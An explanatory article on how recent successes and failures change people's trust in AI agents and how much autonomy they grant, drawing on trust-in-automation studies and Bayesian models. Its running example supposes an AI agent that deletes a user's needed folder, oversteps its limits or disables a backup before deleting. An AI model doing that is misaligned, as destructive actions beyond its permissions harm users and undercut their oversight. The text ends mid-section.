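# How recent successes and failures change the autonomy people give AI

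## Trust, reliance and what counts as over-correction

People who give work to an AI system decide how much of it to check based partly on the system's reputation, how bad a mistake would be, and how the system performed most recently. Psychologists and engineers began studying this decision with autopilots and factory controllers. People now face it with AI agents, which are programs that use a language model to carry out tasks on their own. These agents run commands, edit files, send messages and spend money.

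Suppose a programmer uses an AI agent every day. At first she approves each command before the agent runs it. After 99 tasks without trouble, she turns approvals off. On the hundredth task the agent deletes a folder she needed, and she turns approvals back on that afternoon. Her decision may be reasonable, but it may also be an over-correction, since a single failure outweighed 99 successes. To judge it, we need to know exactly what changed and how much the failure should have changed it.

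### Trust, reliance and granted autonomy

Trust is a person's belief that a system will do a task well, and researchers usually measure it with a rating. Reliance is what the person does, such as following the system's advice or letting it act. Granted autonomy is the set of actions the system may take without a person approving each one. Oversight is checking, approving, interrupting or reversing what the system does. The programmer's trust may have fallen only a little, but her agent went from full autonomy to none because the setting has only two positions.

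The most common definition of trust in this field comes from Lee and See's 2004 review, *Trust in automation*. They define it as the attitude that an agent will help a person reach her goals when the outcome is uncertain and she could lose something. They distinguish trust from reliance because other factors also affect whether people use automation. An operator can trust an automatic controller but not use it because she lacks time or because engaging it takes more effort than it saves. Other papers, such as *Exploring the effect of automation failure on the human's trustworthiness* (2023), define trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to what the other party does, which is closer to an intention to act. Two experiments that both report a fall in trust may therefore have measured different things.

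Trust and reliance are still strongly linked. In *Adjust for Trust*, Srinivasan and Thomason (2026) had medical doctors diagnose 30 cases with a simulated assistant that was right about 71% of the time, and asked them after each case how much they trusted it. When their trust was high, the doctors accepted 26% of the assistant's wrong diagnoses, compared with 8% when it was lower. When their trust was low, they rejected 68% of its correct diagnoses, compared with 40% when it was higher. The researchers did not assign the doctors their level of trust, so part of the difference may be between doctors who trust easily and those who don't. Even so, the results show that a swing in trust in either direction can lead to mistakes.

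Reliance is calibrated when it matches how well the system performs on the task at hand. Several terms describe miscalibrated reliance. Automation bias means following a system's wrong output, or missing a problem because the system did not flag it. It is now a legal term in the EU's AI Act. In the European Commission's text, *Article 14* requires suppliers of high-risk systems to enable the people who oversee them to stay aware of this tendency. Complacency means checking a system less than its failure rate and the stakes call for. According to *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review of the experiments, it occurs when people have several tasks at once and the manual ones compete with the automated one for their attention. People who give an agent a job so that they can do something else are normally in this situation.

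Algorithm aversion, the opposite error, is avoiding an algorithm that outperforms the alternative, typically after seeing it make a mistake. *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) gives the example of a driver who changes route and loses 20 minutes. He shrugs off the delay if he chose the route himself, but becomes reluctant to use his GPS again if it chose the route. Avoiding an algorithm counts as aversion only if the algorithm outperforms the alternative, so a programmer who takes work back from an agent is not averse if she does that work better.

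A user can also rely on an AI system the right amount overall but in the wrong cases. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) compares the user with an ideal decision-maker who must rely on the AI equally often but knows in each case whether the AI or the human is more likely to be right. The gap between the user and this ideal is the loss from not telling good advice from bad. The loss from relying too much or too little is the gap between this ideal and one who can also choose how often to rely on the AI. The programmer who switched every approval back on changed only how much she relies on her agent. If it is careless with deletions but fine at writing tests, she now has to review both.

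### Recent, bad and vivid

The deleted folder was the latest result, and it was both bad and memorable. Each of these qualities can lead people to give an event more weight than it deserves, and we can't separate their effects from a single case like hers.

A recency effect gives extra weight to the latest events, whether they are successes or failures, and a primacy effect gives extra weight to the first ones. Negativity bias means that a failure changes trust more than a success does, wherever it falls in the sequence. Vivid events can also get extra weight, whether they are old or recent, good or bad. A deleted folder is more vivid than a wrong figure in row 4,000 of a spreadsheet, though the wrong figure may do more harm. A disaster that a colleague describes can be vivid too, even though it isn't part of the user's own record with the AI.

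An experimenter can distinguish the effects of recency, negativity bias and vividness. If she moves the same failure from the end of a sequence to the beginning, a recency effect shrinks but negativity bias does not. If she keeps the timing and consequences of a failure fixed and changes only how dramatic it looks, any difference comes from vividness.

### How far one failure should move a user

Over-correction is a change in trust or autonomy larger than the new evidence justifies under a stated standard. The usual standard treats the system as a coin with an unknown bias. Every task is a toss, the chance of success is the same each time, and the user starts with a guess about that chance. Bayes' rule, which tells how to revise a probability in the light of evidence, then comes down to counting:

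estimate = (S × p + successes) / (S + successes + failures)

Here p is the user's starting guess at the success rate, and S is the weight of that guess, measured as the number of results she acts as if she had already seen. A user who thinks every success rate from 0 to 1 is equally likely (a uniform prior) has p = 1/2 and S = 2.

With that prior, 99 successes give an estimated success rate of 100/101, or 0.990. One failure then lowers it by about one percentage point, to 100/102, or 0.980. In general, each result changes the estimate by the gap between the outcome and the old estimate, divided by S plus the number of results so far, including the new one. Early results should therefore change a user's estimate a lot and late ones hardly at all. For example, a failure on the first task lowers the same newcomer's estimate from 1/2 to 1/3.

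Suppose the programmer keeps a running impression instead of a count, and the latest result always makes up a fifth of it. After a failure, her estimate falls from 0.99 to 0.8 × 0.99, or about 0.79. The counting rule gives the third result that same weight of one fifth, so she reacts to every result as if it were the third she had seen.

Negativity bias can also produce the same fall. *Modeling and Predicting Trust Dynamics in Human-Robot Teaming* (2020) describes trust with the same kind of count, except that successes and failures may have different weights. If a user counts one failure as 25, their trust drops to 100/126, or 0.79 again. The two users differ in what happens afterwards.

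| User | Before the failure | Just after | After 14 more successes | Successes needed to return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counts every result equally | 0.990 | 0.980 | 0.983 | 100 |
| Gives the latest result a weight of 0.2 | 0.990 | 0.792 | 0.991 | 14 |
| Counts one failure as 25 | 0.990 | 0.794 | 0.814 | 2,500 |

The recency-weighted user needs 14 straight successes to return, and from the twelfth onwards she thinks better of the agent than the equal count warrants. Giving recent outcomes more weight makes her over-correct at first and then forget the failure too soon. The user who weights failures heavily in practice never returns. The sign of over-correction is how far trust falls. Slow recovery doesn't prove bias, because trust also recovers slowly under the unbiased equal count.

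When the equal count puts the success rate above one half, a failure lowers the estimate more than a success raises it. At 100/101, one more success raises it by about a hundredth of a percentage point, while one failure lowers it by about a whole point, a hundred times as much. This asymmetry requires no bias, because every outcome has the same weight. An experiment in which failures lower trust more than successes raise it therefore shows an error only if failures lower trust by more than the equal count would.

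### What people do against this benchmark

On average, people seem to adjust their expectations of an AI less than Bayes' rule prescribes after seeing it succeed or fail. In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026) gave 240 American adults a simulated assistant that was right in 30% of grammar-checking trials, 60% of travel-planning trials and 90% of trials with questions about pictures. After each of the ten trials in a task, participants learned whether the assistant had been right and estimated how likely it was to be right next time. Their estimates moved in the correct direction, but only about half as far as Bayes' rule prescribes (0.52 of the step).

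Where possible, the researchers set the weight S by asking participants before each task what they would believe after one correct answer and after one wrong one. The shortfall is therefore relative to people's own predictions of how they would react. It may mean that people learn too slowly, or that they overestimate how much the answers will change their beliefs.

The average also hides what individuals do. *The Belief Update Gate* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026) reanalyses the same team's data and finds that 67.3% of reported beliefs did not change at all after feedback. Those that did change moved 0.949 times as far as a Bayesian update would. Because that figure covers only reports that moved, it does not show that people are good Bayesians underneath, and some people may have changed their minds slightly without changing their reports. Reports were also somewhat less likely to change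 after a success than after an equally surprising failure. That could be negativity bias, or it could be that people near the top of the scale had little room left to move up.

Neither analysis settles the programmer's case. The assistant failed in at least one trial out of ten, so participants never saw a long run without failures, and none of them lost a folder. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026; DGP stands for "data-generating process") comes a little closer, because it examines what people do just after a recommendation they seem to regard as plainly wrong. They revised their view on the next task in 10.7% of cases, compared with 22.0% otherwise. But such cases are concentrated among people who rarely revise anyway, and the evidence with statistical controls was mixed.

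In the first of these experiments, participants who finished one task with a belief 10 points higher started the next one 3 to 4 points higher, although the tasks had little in common. The researchers count any carry-over as a departure from rationality. That seems too strict, because the assistant was the same in both tasks and a system's poor performance at one thing is some evidence about its makers. Still, grammar errors are weak evidence of how well an assistant plans travel. Lee and See use the term "functional specificity" for the degree to which trust follows a system's separate functions. When it is low, a failure with one kind of task can lead people to withdraw the system's permissions for all the others.

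### Why most users have not met the rare failure

The counting rule uses the results a user has seen, and most users of a reliable system have seen no failures. Suppose an agent fails once in 500 tasks. The chance of 100 clean tasks in a row is 0.998 to the power of 100, so 82% of users see no failure in their first 100. A user has to run almost 350 tasks before seeing a failure becomes more likely than not. The other 18% see at least one failure in their first 100 tasks, so the failure rate they observe is at least 1%, five times the true rate of 0.2%. After 100 tasks, no user's own record matches the true rate.

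Psychologists call this decisions from experience, as opposed to decisions from description, where people are told the odds. *Decisions From Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice* (Hertwig, Barron and colleagues, 2004) compared the two with 100 students at the Technion in Haifa. Half read the odds of two gambles. The other half clicked two buttons as often as they liked to see what each paid, then chose one for real money.

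One of the six problems resembles the programmer's choice between approving every command, which is a small sure loss, and letting the agent run without approval, which is a gamble. Students chose between a sure loss of 3 points and a 10% chance of losing 32 points. The sure loss is slightly better on average, and 64% of the students who read the odds took it, compared with only 28% of those who learned by clicking.

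This was mostly because the clickers had not seen the bad outcome often enough. They stopped after a median of 15 draws per problem, and averaged over the six problems, 78% of them saw the rare event less often than its probability implied. In the problem with the 32-point loss, all 12 students who had seen the loss less often than expected took the gamble, compared with 6 of the 13 who had seen it at least as often as expected. The order of the draws mattered too. The average payoffs in the second half of a student's draws predicted 75% of the final choices, compared with 59% for the first half.

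Researchers disagree about whether any psychological effect remains after accounting for bad luck in sampling. Fox and Hadar argued in 2006 that small samples explain the gap. Barron and Ursino (2013), in *Underweighting Rare Events in Experience Based Decisions*, replied that the underweighting goes beyond sampling error. The two accounts predict much the same behaviour from a user who has never seen her agent fail, but they differ on the remedy. If small samples fully explain the gap, telling her the true failure rate should be enough.

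Giving too much weight to recent events is consistent with both the programmer's laxity before the failure and her over-correction after it. A rare failure is seldom among the latest events, so people who judge this way give it too little weight on most days and too much on the day it happens. The programmer became lax because she took the absence of failures so far to mean there would be none. Pure Bayesian counting would not have led her to that conclusion. Starting from a uniform prior, 100 clean tasks still leave an estimated failure rate of 1 in 102, about five times the true rate of 1 in 500.

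### When a large reaction is right

This arithmetic assumes a fixed success rate, which real systems don't have. If the vendor replaced the underlying model the night before the hundredth task, the 99 successes belong to a different system, though they may still be evidence about the new one. If she gives them the weight of ten results at a success rate of 0.99, a single failure should lower her estimate to 0.90. Lee and See call trust temporally specific when it follows moment-to-moment changes in what a system can do, including changes caused by a new situation rather than by the machine. If a system changes often and without notice, it is sensible to give the latest result a constant weight. A weight as high as 0.2 suits a system whose record goes out of date within a handful of tasks, but it is too high for one that has stayed the same for months.

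A failure can also reveal a kind of fault that the user did not know about. Say the programmer thinks it 95% likely that her agent is sound and oversteps its limits once in 100,000 tasks, and 5% likely that it has a flaw that makes it overstep once in 100. Ninety-nine clean tasks lower the chance of the flaw to about 2%, and one overstep then raises it to 95%. These numbers are invented, but any large gap between the two rates has a similar effect. Her estimate of the agent's success rate barely changes, because even a flawed agent stays within its limits 99 times in 100. But she now thinks the agent probably has the flaw, so she has good reason to take away the permission it affects until she understands it.

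This is also the easiest excuse for over-correcting, since almost any failure looks new to the person who has just suffered it. A fair check is whether she would have listed the failure as expected on the day she switched the approvals off. She would probably have listed an agent occasionally deleting the wrong file, but not an agent disabling the backup before deleting a file.

Severe harm is a separate reason for caution, because it bears on what the agent may do rather than how often it succeeds. If the programmer already knew that a deletion could ruin her, she should have kept the approvals on from the start. The failure justifies a large change only insofar as it taught her how bad the damage could be, or raised the estimated odds of failure enough to make checking worthwhile. A single failure can raise them enough even though the success rate drops by only one point, because the estimated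 failure rate roughly doubles, from 1 in 101 to 1 in 51. Suppose that approving the commands for a task takes a dollar's worth of her time and catches every failure. Before the hundredth task, approval was worthwhile if a failure would cost more than $101. After that task failed, the threshold is $51. Switching the approvals back on is therefore right for tasks with between $51 and $101 at stake. It is an over-correction for tasks with less at stake, and she should never have switched them off for tasks with more.

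## How much trust one failure costs and one success earns

The counting rule specifies how much one failure should lower an estimate. To measure how much trust actually falls, experimenters have people work with a machine for dozens of trials, make the machine fail on some, and ask people to rate their trust after each trial.

### The pump that failed on trials 26 and 40

In 1992 John Lee and Neville Moray published an experiment in which people ran a simulated orange juice pasteurization plant. Participants could set each of its two pumps and its heater to automatic or control it by hand. According to *Toward quantifying trust dynamics* (Yang, Schemanske and Searle, 2021), they did 10 training trials and 50 experimental trials over three days, and rated their trust from 1 to 10 after each one. A pump failed to respond accurately on trials 26 and 40. Trust rose slightly while the pumps worked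 and fell sharply after each fault.

Lee and Moray then fitted an equation that predicts each rating partly from the one before it. Raeth and Reising (1998), in *Building the LEM2\*R3 Model of Pilot Trust and Dynamic Workload Allocation*, who wanted to predict how far pilots would trust cockpit software, give the fitted numbers:

trust now = 0.570 × last trust − 0.740 × fault now + 0.296 × last fault + 0.062 × performance now − 0.013 × last performance

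Performance measures how efficiently the plant worked, on a scale from 0 to 100. Fault is 0 when nothing goes wrong, and otherwise a code from 1 to 4 for how far the pump deviated from its setting, with 4 meaning about 35%. The full model also has a random term for anything else that affects a rating.

The first term carries over 57% of the last trust rating, so the effect of a past event shrinks by 43% per trial. The second term is the immediate loss of trust from a fault, which is 2.96 points for a fault of size 4. The third term adds back some trust if there was a fault on the previous trial, because the carry-over alone would leave too much of the loss. In this example, 1.69 points of the loss would carry over to the next trial, and the third term adds back 1.18. Trust is therefore still half a point lower after one trial without a fault, and 0.29 lower after two. If the fault continues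 instead, the loss grows to about 4.1 points.

The two performance terms work the same way with the signs reversed. If the plant loses 10 points of performance for one trial, trust falls by another 0.62 and is still 0.22 lower on the next trial. The equation has no separate term for a success, so a trial without a fault raises trust only because older losses fade and the plant performs well.

For an operator who follows this equation, five sixths of the direct effect of a single fault disappears after one good trial. According to Raeth and Reising, Lee and Moray found that adding events from two and three trials back did not improve the fit, so Moray concluded that people in that experiment looked only one trial back. That conclusion is a little misleading, because the last rating already reflects earlier faults. Lee (1992) reports in his dissertation on a simulated pasteurization plant,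 *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation*, that the effects of faults were spread over several trials.

The equation is hard to apply outside the juice plant. In *A review of mathematical models of human trust in automation*, Rodriguez Rodriguez, Bustamante Orellana and colleagues (2023) object that it doesn't explain why past trust, faults and performance should simply add up, and that anyone who wants a more general model must first define a fault and a performance score. It's not obvious, for example, what fault value to assign when an AI deletes a folder. Engineers still use the model, and *Biomimetic Approach to Designing Trust-Based Robot-to-Human Object Handover* (2025) draws on it for robots that hand parts to assembly workers.

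### Three to one

Two faults in 50 trials are too few to learn much about how far a typical failure lowers trust. Yang and colleagues used an aid that failed more often. They showed 75 adults (average age 23) 150 pictures for two seconds each, then had them write about famous people for four minutes to make the memory test harder. In each of 40 trials, participants saw two pictures and picked the one they remembered. A decision aid suggested left or right, and they chose again. They then learned whether their final answer was correct, and therefore whether the aid's suggestion was, and rated their trust from 0 to 100.

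The aid was right 70%, 80% or 90% of the time, depending on the group. Participants knew it was imperfect but not how often it failed. The table gives the average change in trust for each combination of events. It leaves out cases where people changed an answer the aid had agreed with, because almost nobody did this.

| First answer | Aid's suggestion | Final answer | Change in trust |
|---|---|---|---|
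| Wrong | Right | Right | +1.9 |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | +1.6 |
| Right | Right | Right | +1.2 |
| Right | Wrong | Right | −3.7 |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | −4.2 |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | −5.0 |

The researchers isolated the effect of the aid by comparing rows that differ only in whether its suggestion was right. When people were wrong both times, a failure lowered trust by 4.2 points and a success raised it by 1.6. When people were right both times, a failure lowered trust by 3.7 points and a success raised it by 1.2. A failure therefore lowered trust about three times as much as a success raised it.

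Participants' trust fell about three times as much after a failure as it rose after a success, which is negativity bias but also about what unbiased counting would produce. Suppose someone starts from a uniform prior, counts every result equally, and thinks the aid is right about 75% of the time. Over these trials, each new result has an average weight of 6.4% in her estimate, so a failure lowers it by 4.8 points on average (0.75 × 6.4) and a success raises it by 1.6 (0.25 × 6.4). The participants' averages are close to both numbers. The match may be partly luck, because a trust rating is not an estimated success rate and averages can hide people who react far too much or too little, but a three-to-one ratio is not evidence of over-correction.

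After the last trial, trust averaged 57 for the 70% reliable aid, 74 for the 80% reliable aid and 82 for the 90% reliable aid. The researchers found no significant effect of reliability on the size of individual changes in trust, so they attribute the final differences to the number of failures each group experienced.

After the aid made a mistake, the outcome of the task also affected how much trust fell. When a participant had the right answer and the aid suggested a wrong one, trust fell by 5.0 points if the participant switched and by 3.7 if they kept their answer, even though the aid made the same mistake in both cases. Yang and colleagues call this outcome bias, which means judging a decision by how things turned out. Some of the difference may have another cause, because participants chose when to switch and may have followed bad advice when they trusted the aid most and so had more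 trust to lose. After a correct suggestion, the final outcome made no significant difference to trust.

The change in trust also depended on whether participants had first answered correctly themselves. A correct suggestion raised trust by 1.9 points if they had been wrong, but only 1.2 if they had been right. A wrong suggestion lowered it by 5.0 points if they had been right and 4.2 if they had been wrong too, though the evidence for that difference is weaker (p = 0.07). The researchers count this as a second bias, but it could be partly sensible, because a picture that a participant recognised unaided was probably easy, and failing at an easy task is stronger evidence that an aid is unreliable than failing at a hard one. By the same logic, a programmer should lose more trust in an agent that deletes a folder no programmer would have deleted than in one that can't fix a bug she couldn't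 fix either.

### A model that never forgets

Yaohui Guo and Jessie Yang built the larger effect of failures into a model of trust. In *Modeling and Predicting Trust Dynamics in Human-Robot Teaming*, they treat trust as a Beta distribution, a curve over the values from 0 to 1 whose shape depends on two positive numbers, α and β. Here α is the accumulated weight of good experience with the system, and β is the accumulated weight of bad experience. The model's best guess at a person's trust is the mean of the curve:

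trust = α / (α + β)

Each success adds a fixed amount to α, and each failure adds a fixed amount to β. This is the counting rule with separate weights for successes and failures. Because α + β keeps growing, later events change trust less, and trust stabilizes.

Suppose a user starts at (20, 1), which gives a trust of 20/21, or 0.95. A failure worth 5 takes her to (20, 6), and her trust falls to 20/26, or 0.77. If each success is worth 1, she needs 100 of them to reach (120, 6), which is 0.95 again. The general rule is simple:

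successes needed = (weight of a failure ÷ weight of a success) × (α ÷ β)

The second factor is the odds implied by her trust before the failure, here 20 to 1. Recovery therefore takes longest for the systems people trusted most. A user who starts at (3, 1), with a trust of 0.75, needs 15 successes to recover from the same failure.

Here too, a user with a recency effect regains trust much sooner. If she gives the latest result a constant weight of 0.19, for example, one failure produces the same fall from 0.95 to 0.77.

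| User | Just after the failure | After 5 successes | After 10 successes | Successes needed to return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beta model, failure worth 5 | 0.77 | 0.81 | 0.83 | 100 |
| Latest result has a weight of 0.19 | 0.77 | 0.92 | 0.97 | 8 |

In the Beta model, the old failure keeps its full weight, and new successes can only dilute it. If each new result instead gets a constant weight, it reduces the weight of all earlier results. Whatever that constant is, as long as it is the same for successes and failures, the number of successes needed to restore trust cannot exceed the odds before the failure, which are 20 to 1 in this example.

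The two users also react differently to a second failure that comes 20 successes after the first. The Beta user's trust falls by about 0.09, less than half as much as the first time. The recency-weighted user's trust falls by 0.19 again, because by then the first failure barely affects her trust.

Raeth and Reising simulated how faster forgetting would affect trust over a combat mission. They extended Lee and Moray's equation to cover danger and a longer history, and assumed that inexperienced pilots give recent events much more weight than experienced pilots do. After seven faults, trust fell to 14% of its maximum for the simulated inexperienced pilot and 19% for the experienced one, but the inexperienced pilot's trust recovered to 90% about 17 minutes earlier. No real pilots took part, so the simulation only illustrates how, under this assumption, people who forget faster lose more trust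 and regain it sooner.

### How long recovery takes

The best test of these predictions comes from Dietrich Manzey's group in Berlin. *Misuse of automation* (Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey, 2010) describes an experiment in which 88 engineering students looked after the simulated life support system of a spacecraft. An automated aid diagnosed faults, five in every half hour, and the students could check each diagnosis against the raw data before accepting it. After about four hours of training and a test on another day, they learned that the aid was highly reliable but not perfect and that they should always check it.

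For one group, the aid's first diagnosis was wrong and the next 20 were right. Trust dropped sharply and had not fully recovered after five correct diagnoses. The researchers estimate that it took about 20 correct diagnoses to make up for the one failure. When the aid then failed again, trust fell less than it had the first time. In 2012 the same three researchers published a similar experiment, with one or two failures among 20 successes, and again found a sharp fall in trust.

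Slow recovery and a milder second fall both fit the Beta model. If the students' initial trust was equivalent to 0.8, or odds of 4 to 1, and they needed 20 successes to recover from a failure, then one failure weighed as much as five successes. A recency-weighted student who treated successes and failures alike would have needed at most four successes to recover. The 0.8 is only an illustration, and the 20 is rough because the students rated their trust once per half-hour block.

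People in automated cars regained trust much faster. In a driving-simulator experiment published in 2019, a car overtook other vehicles seven times, and participants rated their trust from 1 to 7 after each manoeuvre. Before the fourth rating, the automation broke down for 16 of the 31 participants, and the car signalled, slowed and stopped at the side of the road. Their average trust fell from 5.69 to 5.06. It rose to 5.74 after the next manoeuvre, which had no breakdown, and to 5.99 by the seventh, not significantly different from the 5.72 of those who had no breakdown. The longer questionnaire at the fourth rating may explain part of the drop, since trust also fell by 0.11 in the group without a breakdown.

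With ratings like these, the Beta model predicts that trust takes about four successes to recover, even if a failure counts no more than a success. Lee and Moray's equation comes closer, because it predicts that most of the lost trust returns after one good trial. But successes are harder to count in driving than in diagnosis, because a car that keeps its lane and distance for several minutes gives its driver many small successes, not just one per overtaking manoeuvre. The breakdown was also harmless, and drivers may have given the car credit for stopping safely.

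Expectations probably matter as well. In a second experiment with 47 people, the researchers warned some participants beforehand that reflections from large white surfaces could confuse the sensors, and let them try out the emergency stop. After the breakdown, these participants' trust fell only from 5.75 to 5.67, compared with a fall from 5.60 to 5.13 among those who had received no such preparation. Each of these groups had only 11 or 12 people, but the result makes sense because users learn less from a failure they already expect.

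Even in the simulator, trust didn't always recover quickly. In the first experiment, the car also reached its limits twice and asked the driver to take over. Trust recovered after the first request, but after the second it fell in both groups and had not recovered by the final rating, although the car had done nothing worse.

These experiments cover hours at most. Renata and Lee point out in *Modeling Automation Trust Diffusion in Teams* that studies of whether trust converges over time usually last only hours or days. Someone who uses an agent for a year may forget a failure, or retell it so often that it stays fresh. Neither the Beta model nor Lee and Moray's equation was fitted to data from people with such long experience.

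### Checking after trust has recovered

In the Berlin experiment, students who had seen an early failure kept checking more of the data even after their trust recovered. They checked 97.4% of the data needed to verify each diagnosis, compared with 92.0% for the other students, and the gap did not close over the two hours. Both groups spent about the same time on their checks.

At the end of the session, the aid gave every student a wrong diagnosis. Two of the 44 students who had already seen it fail accepted the diagnosis, compared with nine of the 44 who had not. One early failure thus improved oversight with little downside, though these students had strict instructions to check everything, and a busy office worker has no such instructions.

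A long run of successes weakened oversight less than Reichenbach and colleagues expected. Six of 44 students accepted the wrong diagnosis after five correct ones, and five of 44 did so after twenty. With so few errors, the experiment could easily have missed a real difference. Five of the eleven who accepted the wrong diagnosis had opened all the data needed to check it, so a log of their clicks would have shown a complete check. Four of those five could not correctly recall what the data showed.

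Raeth and Reising report a similar lag described by Victor Riley, who studied how people decide to use automation. Riley suggested that if a pilot can do a job by hand and the automation mainly saves effort, the pilot will switch it off quickly when it fails and back on more slowly when it recovers. Raeth and Reising write that his experimental evidence supports this. The programmer can also do the work by hand, and her agent mainly saves her effort. After a week, her trust may be back to normal while the approvals stay on because nothing prompts her to reconsider them.

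Whether people hand over control also depends on how confident they are in doing the task themselves. In Lee's dissertation, operators' trust in the automatic controllers, confidence in their own manual control and individual biases together explained 60.9% to 86.5% of the variation in how much they used the controllers. A failure that lowers someone's trust in a machine may therefore have little effect on how much they use it if they have even less confidence in themselves. Operators also monitored the controllers they distrusted more often than the ones they trusted.

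### When a better aid loses trust

*Trust with increasing and decreasing reliability* (Rittenberg, Holland and colleagues, 2024) reports a case in which trust in an aid fell as the aid improved, whereas every model so far predicts that a run of successes will raise trust. Participants had to identify the dominant colour in an image, with a recommendation from the aid. Over 300 trials, the aid's reliability rose from 50% to 100% for one group and fell from 100% to 50% for another. Trust fell in both groups. The Cognitive and Motor Performance Lab, which ran the study, reports that trust in the improving aid kept falling even once the aid was always right.

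Part of the explanation is that participants received no direct feedback on the aid's performance. The researchers suggest that people decided early on that its advice was useless, stopped paying attention to it and never noticed the improvement. Participants may also have blamed the aid for their own errors, because without feedback they could only compare its answers with theirs. Someone who is wrong in 20% of trials will disagree with a perfect aid in those trials, and may think the aid is wrong each time.

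Trust changes with the performance people perceive, but Lee and Moray's equation and the Beta model both use the system's real performance as their input. An agent's user perceives only part of that performance. She sees at once that a program crashes, but she may never learn that a summary left something out, or that a change she rejected was correct.

People may rate an aid as less trustworthy without relying on it less. *Calibrating Trust, Reliance and Dependence in Variable-Reliability Automation* (2024) raises the possibility that people depend more on an aid as it becomes more reliable, even while their trust in it declines. The basis for this is participants' performance in earlier work, which might reflect such a pattern.

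### Who reacts to failures

The averages in these experiments combine people who respond very differently. Chung and Yang (2024), in *Predicting Trust Dynamics Type Using Seven Personal Characteristics*, fitted the Beta model separately to each of 130 people, most of them in their early twenties. Participants used a joystick to keep a drifting circle on target while an automated detector warned them of people in photos from a swarm of drones. They could see only the circle or the photos at any one time, so they lost points on the tracking task when they checked a warning. The detector was right between 62% and 70% of the time. After each of 100 trials, participants learned whether it had been right and rated their trust.

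The researchers sorted the participants into three groups by their average trust and by how well the model predicted it. In the largest group, with 91 people, a success added 2.21 to α on average and a failure added 1.88 to β, so failures counted slightly less than successes. These people also started with high values, about 232 for α and 128 for β, so one failure would lower the trust of a person with these average values by only a third of a percentage point. Averages of fitted numbers can be misleading because a few extreme values may pull them up. But Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju also found that most of their participants' reports about a simulated AI assistant hardly changed after feedback.

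Another 25 people, whom the researchers call disbelievers, started with low trust and gave a failure about 15 times the weight of a success. On average across all 130 participants, a failure weighed 1.6 times as much as a success, but without the disbelievers it weighed slightly less. Reporting only the overall average would therefore wrongly suggest that the largest group also gave failures more weight.

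The remaining 14 people, the oscillators, also gave failures more weight than successes on average, and their trust swung widely. The detector's record explained these swings poorly. On a scale from 0 to 1, the model's typical error was 0.24 for oscillators, compared with 0.06 for the largest group. An oscillator who controlled an agent's permissions might change them often, for reasons that had little to do with the agent's performance.

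The disbelievers' caution lowered their scores. They checked the photos themselves in 78% of trials, compared with 51% in the largest group, and followed the detector without looking in 18%, compared with 42%. They were not significantly better at detecting threats, and they were worse at keeping the circle on target because they spent more time on the photos. Their total score averaged 963 out of 1,500, compared with 1,082 for the people who had trusted the detector more.

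## People who abandon an algorithm after seeing it err

In the drone experiment, people could decide trial by trial whether to follow the detector. Other experimenters let people choose whether a machine's work or a human's would determine their pay, after some of them had watched the machine make mistakes.

### Betting on the worse forecaster

In the first of the five experiments that Dietvorst and colleagues published in 2015, 361 people in a lab at the Wharton School acted as admissions officers. They read facts about real business students, such as test scores, essay quality and work experience, and forecast each student's success as a percentile relative to classmates. Analysts had built a statistical model that made forecasts from the same facts.

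In the first stage, one group made 15 forecasts and saw the right answer after each. Another saw 15 of the model's forecasts with the right answers, a third did both, and a control group skipped the stage. Before forecasting for ten more students, everyone chose whether the model's forecasts or their own would count for all ten. They earned $1 for each counted forecast within 5 percentiles of the truth. Collins reanalysed the original data in *An example data analysis* and reported how many people in each group chose the model.

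| What participants had seen | Chose the model | Share |
|---|---|---|
| No forecasts | 59 of 91 | 65% |
| Their own forecasts | 57 of 90 | 63% |
| The model's forecasts | 23 of 90 | 26% |
| Both | 21 of 90 | 23% |

People were less than half as likely to bet on the model after watching it err. Seeing their own errors barely affected their willingness to bet on themselves, even though those errors were larger. Among people who saw both, the model missed by an average of 23.1 percentiles and the participants by 26.7. Over the ten paid forecasts, the model would have earned an average of $1.78, compared with $1.38 for the participants' own forecasts.

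The result held in a second task, ranking American states by their number of departing airline passengers, where people's errors were almost twice as large as the model's. It also held when people chose between the model's forecasts and another participant's, although they were then more willing to bet on the model than when the alternative was their own forecasts.

### Why the choice was an over-correction

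Participants had good reason to think less of the model after seeing it perform. In the larger of the two airline experiments, people who had seen no forecasts expected the model to rank 30 of the 50 states exactly right, but it ranked only 6 exactly right. People who had seen its forecasts still expected about 15, so they lowered their expectations too little relative to the model's actual accuracy.

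Their choice is harder to defend, because it should have depended on which forecaster was better. Across the five experiments, 741 people saw both sets of forecasts, and the model had the smaller average error for 610 of them. In the MBA experiment, the model beat 61 of the 90 people who saw both. The test statistic that Dietvorst and colleagues report implies that 19 of those 61 (31%) bet on the model, compared with only 2 of the 29 it had not beaten. So participants did consider relative performance, but those who had seen the model beat them were still only about half as likely to choose it as people who had never seen its forecasts, 64% of whom chose it. Learning that both forecasters are poor is no reason to switch to the human if the model is still better.

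The aversion persisted in a second experiment, in which all 206 participants saw both the model's and human forecasts and some knew from the start that their pay would depend on average error. This weakens one possible defence of the earlier participants, which is that they were paid for near-hits and not for a low average error. The model came within 5 percentiles about 18% of the time and people about 14%, so over 15 forecasts the model would typically lead by less than one hit, and someone counting hits could reasonably have missed its advantage.

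People may also care more about perfection than about averages. According to Chicago Booth's *What Are Human Rights in an A.I. World?*, Dietvorst and Bharti later found that the first unit of forecasting error feels worse than the fifth, so people will accept more very bad forecasts for a better chance of very good ones. This could lead them to reject a model that is consistently mediocre. But it does not explain the 2015 results well, because participants in the airline experiments thought the model was more likely than a person to be exactly right.

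Participants also believed that people are better than models at learning from mistakes and improving with practice, so they may have chosen their own forecasts because they expected to improve. They did not improve; in the MBA experiment, their average error in the paid round was 26.6 percentiles, almost the same as before.

People had to bet on either the model or the human, so a modest drop in confidence in the model led to a large drop in the share betting on it. Confidence in the model averaged 3.04 on a five-point scale in the control group and 2.63 among people who had seen both sets of forecasts. The second group had about the same confidence in themselves (2.66), and most people who were equally confident in both bet on the human. The share betting on the model was 65% in the control group and 23% in the second group. The programmer's approvals switch also offers only two options,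 so a small change in confidence can have a similarly large effect.

### A small amount of control

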